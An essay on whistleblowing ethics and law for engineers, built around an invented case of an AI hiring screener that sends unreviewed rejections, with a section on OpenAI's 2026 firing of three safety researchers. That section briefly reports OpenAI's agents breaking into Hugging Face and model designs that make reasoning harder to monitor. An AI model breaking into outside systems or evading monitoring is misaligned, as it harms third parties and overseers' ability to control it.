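Suppose an in-house engineer at the employer with a thousand applicants built its screener on Claude. On Tuesday her manager tells her to switch on automatic rejection by Friday for everyone outside the top 50. The system will name a recruiter as the reviewer of all 950 rejections and give him a button that confirms 200 at a time. The company promises on its careers page that a person considers every application. In the engineer's latest test, the software lost text from 12 of 100 résumés.

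### Going public

Philosophers have written most about the most drastic response, which is to take the matter outside the company without permission. According to The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, the standard framework in business ethics comes from Richard De George. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it in De George's own words. An engineer may go public about an unsafe product if

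1. the harm will be serious and considerable,
2. she has told her superiors, and
3. she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

De George was writing about dangerous products, and losing a chance at one job is a smaller harm. Most of the roughly 48 people wrongly rejected in the earlier example can apply elsewhere. If a vendor sold the same set-up to 200 such employers, they would wrongly reject about 9,600 people, and that harm is easier to call considerable.

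The third condition is too strict for an engineer with a Friday deadline, since few engineers can get a hearing from the board in three days. A more sensible version, taught at TU Delft, requires her to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because she cannot know whether a newspaper would print the story or whether her employer would respond by reading the applications. On De George's view, she will therefore often be free to speak but seldom obliged to.

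The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this theory has many exceptions and fits real whistleblowers badly. The theory rests on a duty to prevent harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a lot and often fail to prevent any harm. Some expose a wrong, such as a deception, that has injured nobody.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must reveal serious wrongdoing she knows about through her job if her work would otherwise contribute to it. She must have good reason to believe this, and it must be true. On this view, it matters a great deal that the engineer would build the button that makes 950 unread rejections look reviewed. She does not have to show that speaking out would get anyone an interview.

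One difficulty with Davis's view is that a payroll clerk who came across the same records would have no such duty, although he could prevent just as much harm. Another is that the engineer might end her part in the wrong by moving to a different project, which would not help the applicants. Davis could answer that her code is still running. Defenders of De George also argue that the paradoxes Davis attributes to his theory come from misreading it.

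The two theories are most useful for different decisions. Complicity is a good reason for the engineer to refuse to build the button, but it doesn't help her much in deciding whether to call a journalist. Calling one can hurt colleagues and customers, so she should do it only if she expects it to do some good.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, compares two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Loyalty delays leaving and so gives complaints time to work. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but if the people who care most go first, nobody is left to complain.

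Wiblin similarly argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections influence AI companies partly because the companies fear losing talent. A retailer with one engineer working on its hiring software may have less to fear. Hirschman's theory is also more about what works than what is right, and it leaves out the applicants, who can neither resign from the company nor speak at its meetings.

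### Loyalty, secrets and mistakes

Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* notes that scholars disagree about whether whistleblowing is disloyal by definition. Loyalty is a good reason to go to the manager first and give the company time to fix the problem. But an employer has no legitimate claim to an employee's help in misleading applicants, so loyalty is a weak reason to give it.

Confidentiality limits what an engineer may disclose more than whether she may speak. The screener's files contain a thousand people's work histories, some with explanations of illness. If she sends those files to a reporter, she harms the people she wants to protect. She can usually make her point with totals, such as how many rejections were sent and how many files a person opened.

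She may also be wrong. The recruiter may have set aside two days to read every file before he presses the button, without her knowing. Her test is also imprecise, since 12 failures in 100 résumés are consistent with a true failure rate of about 7% to 20%. A suspicion is enough reason to ask her manager, but a public accusation can damage a named recruiter's career and is hard to withdraw. The further she takes the complaint, the stronger her evidence should be.

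The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) questions whether employees have any duty to speak out, since employers often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers. This risk weakens a duty to go public far more than a duty to email a manager.

### What happened to engineers who objected

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee's experience closely resembles the invented case. A client wanted software that rounded down the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners certain kinds of insurance. The engineer suggested a third answer, "maybe", for houses on the boundary, so that someone would check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the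 work, and he quit.

Another interviewee helped build a job-matching application for an aid organisation and worried that nobody was vetting the employers properly. He cited the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers. A director told him that his contract meant he could not be fired, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over.

Some objections succeeded. When an engineer reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. A hospital software developer refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered the update. A researcher who was uneasy about a system for identifying faces argued that the team was too small to build it, and persuaded his managers to build an easier one that only checks whether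 two pictures show the same person.

Widder and colleagues found that concerns about bugs were easier to resolve than concerns about features that managers had asked for. In the invented case, the missing text is a bug and the automatic rejections are a feature. The engineer can probably get the extraction software repaired, but she should expect more resistance when she questions the button.

Participants also described anxiety and depression, and one vomited in the car park before work because of what his employer wanted him to do. Savings, supportive parents and having no dependants made it easier to object. A work visa made it harder, because some visa holders who lose their jobs must quickly find another or leave the country. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) later surveyed 217 software practitioners to examine how demographics affect ethical advocacy.

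People with concerns chose to take part in the 2022 study, so it can't show how often objections succeed or how often employers punish objectors. The participants also described their own conduct, and their managers might tell these stories differently. But most of them were contractors, worked for business suppliers or had jobs outside the technology industry, so they resemble the people who build hiring tools more than researchers at OpenAI do.

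### From Tuesday to the regulator

The engineer should first write to her manager, perhaps saying, "If I switch this on, about 950 people will get rejections that nobody has considered. We promise otherwise on our careers page, and Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review each one first. Can we hold the emails until someone has read the files?" This takes little effort and lets the manager correct her if she has misunderstood the plan. It also helps to mention that the company could lose its access to Claude.

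The engineer's manager should get her an answer before Friday, with reasons, from someone who can change the plan. If the answer is that the recruiter will read every file over the next week, she can build the system to wait for his review and no longer has a reason to object.

If the manager tells her to go ahead anyway, she should gather evidence that someone else can check. For example, the system's records might show that the recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes during a trial run. She should save the test results, the dates and the manager's instruction, but leave out applicants' names. She should keep these files on the company's systems, because copying them to a private account could give the company a separate, valid reason to dismiss her. The employer should give her time to test and not delete the records.

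Next she takes the matter to someone above or outside her manager's team, such as the head of recruitment or the privacy officer, because her manager may lack the authority to change the plan or may have promised it to somebody. At this stage the employer owes her a channel that doesn't lead back to the people she is complaining about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. Even a well-designed channel achieves little if employees don't trust it. *Call on AI companies* reports that, in interviews, many current and former employees of leading AI companies didn't know, understand or trust their employers' internal channels.

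On Friday she can refuse this particular task because she has a duty not to support false claims of human review. She does not need to meet De George's five conditions, since refusing does not involve revealing anything or accusing anyone. She should give her reason openly and offer to build an honest alternative, such as a queue that releases a rejection only after the recruiter has opened the file.

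Quiet sabotage is a poor substitute for objecting openly. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents deliberately built a bad version of a system for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. If an engineer secretly made a screening system work badly, it would reject the wrong people, and the managers responsible for it would not know.

A decent employer reassigns an engineer who refuses a project and doesn't punish her. One respondent's company let anyone opt out of military projects. But reassignment protects only her conscience, because a colleague can still turn on the automatic rejections in an afternoon.

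Resignation makes sense if the company insists that an engineer do the work, or if she can't stay without helping to mislead people. Its effect on everyone else is uncertain. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents turned down a contract and saw the company hire somebody else. Another engineer heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Someone who resigns also loses access to the records and, in the United States, will usually find it harder to claim unlawful dismissal. An engineer with a family to support or a visa to keep has no duty to give up her income over one vacancy.

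An employer should not make departing employees give up money to keep the right to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that the company has since removed the policy.

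The engineer can report outside the company whether or not she resigns. If the practice is unlawful, she should normally start with the regulator, which can demand records and keep them confidential. In the EU that is the data-protection authority, and in Colorado it will be the attorney general. Most American states have no rule against rejections that no person has reviewed, so there she may only be able to report to Anthropic that the company has breached its contract.

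An employee should go to a journalist only as a last resort. For a single vacancy the case for publicity is weak, because the employer will have filled the job before the story appears. It is much stronger when a vendor misleads applicants to hundreds of employers, or an agency stops people's housing benefit in the same way. Even then, her employer should not retaliate against her for an honest report, or use a confidentiality agreement to keep her from talking to a regulator.

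### Which complaints the law protects

In almost every American state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. An engineer's protection therefore depends on what she complains about and to whom.

| Complaint | Law | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminates | Title VII and similar US laws on age and disability | Yes, if she reasonably believes it |
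| Reviewers have too little time | National Labor Relations Act | Probably, if employees raise it together |
| The practice breaks a law | California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes, if she works in California and tells the company or the government |
| An AI model could cause a catastrophe | California's SB 53 | No, unread rejections fall far below the threshold |
| Software decided a dismissal | California's SB 947 | Only if the tool judges employees |
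| The practice breaches the GDPR | EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds |

Title VII bars employers from punishing an employee for opposing what she reasonably believes is unlawful discrimination, even if she turns out to be wrong. She has to make clear that discrimination is her concern, for example by reporting that "the cutoff removes Black applicants at twice the rate of White applicants." Title VII does not protect a complaint that the software loses text from two-column résumés, although that fault may harm more people. If she is dismissed, she also has to prove that the company would have kept her if she had not complained, which is hard if her manager has other criticisms on file.

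The National Labor Relations Act separately protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors, independent contractors and government staff. Recruiters who jointly object to a target of 200 files a day are complaining about their own working conditions, and the engineer could join them. If she objects alone and only on behalf of the applicants, the Act probably doesn't protect her.

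Section 1102.5 is broader than either of these. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, it protects California workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, internally or to the government. It does not protect workers who warn about dangers that break no law. A breach of Anthropic's usage policy isn't by itself a violation of law, and Anthropic is neither her employer nor the government, so the section would not protect her if she reported a breach to Anthropic.

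AI-specific whistleblower laws will seldom help someone who builds a hiring tool. SB 53, a California law on the largest AI models, protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues describe that as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so a disclosure about 9,600 wrongful rejections would not qualify.

A broader proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. A lost job interview is not such a danger, but the bill also covers violations of federal law in developing or using AI, so a report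 that a screening tool breaks Title VII might qualify. An engineer at a vendor of AI screening tools would more clearly work for an "AI company" than an engineer at a supermarket that built its own tool.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, is aimed mainly at companies that train the most capable models. In September, Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would give the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI.

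National Law Review reports that SB 947, California's new law on automated discipline and dismissal, bans retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under the law or help enforce it. An engineer could rely on this ban if she helped the state investigate software that picks employees to fire, but not if she complained about software that rejects applicants.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the federal government's behalf over fraud and may receive part of the money recovered. An engineer might have such a case if their employer charged a federal agency for human reviews that never took place.

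The European Union protects a complaint like hers more clearly. Its Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection, and a rejection that no person reviewed may breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but she may report directly to the authority instead. If her employer then punishes her, it must prove that it did so for another reason. The directive protects disclosures to the press in fewer situations, such as when the authority has failed to act. It will also cover breaches of the AI Act's duties on hiring once those duties take effect.

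United Kingdom law protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows, for example, a breach of a legal obligation. Automatically rejecting an applicant is often lawful there, so her complaint should be about a missing safeguard, such as the applicant's right to human intervention.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an employee was punished for objecting or for breaching confidentiality. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on the safety of advanced models and had warned inside the company about new designs that could make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor.

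The researchers say OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and removed company secrets before sharing it. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

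OpenAI replies that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but doesn't say what it was.

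Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds details that fit either account. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak to The Information about its model designs, and its investigators suspected Greenblatt, who denies it. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to him. Korbak calls that a basic security practice, while OpenAI says it had not approved Signal but did not fire them for that alone. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she opened one message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

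Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. When messages disappear, an employer cannot check what its staff disclosed, and the staff cannot prove their innocence. But an employer that gives no written reasons for a dismissal can hardly expect colleagues to believe that the objections played no part. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. OpenAI says it encourages such debate and has never dismissed anyone for it.

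The dispute also shows that permission can determine whether someone is a whistleblower. Under Oxford University Press's definition, a whistleblower contacts someone she is not authorised to contact. If OpenAI approved the conversations, as the researchers say it did, the researchers were doing their jobs rather than blowing the whistle. An engineer who has to discuss a screener with an outside auditor should therefore get written permission that names the auditor, the topics and the means of communication. If her employer later objects to what she said, both can consult the same document.

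On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give the assessors less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, is not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.
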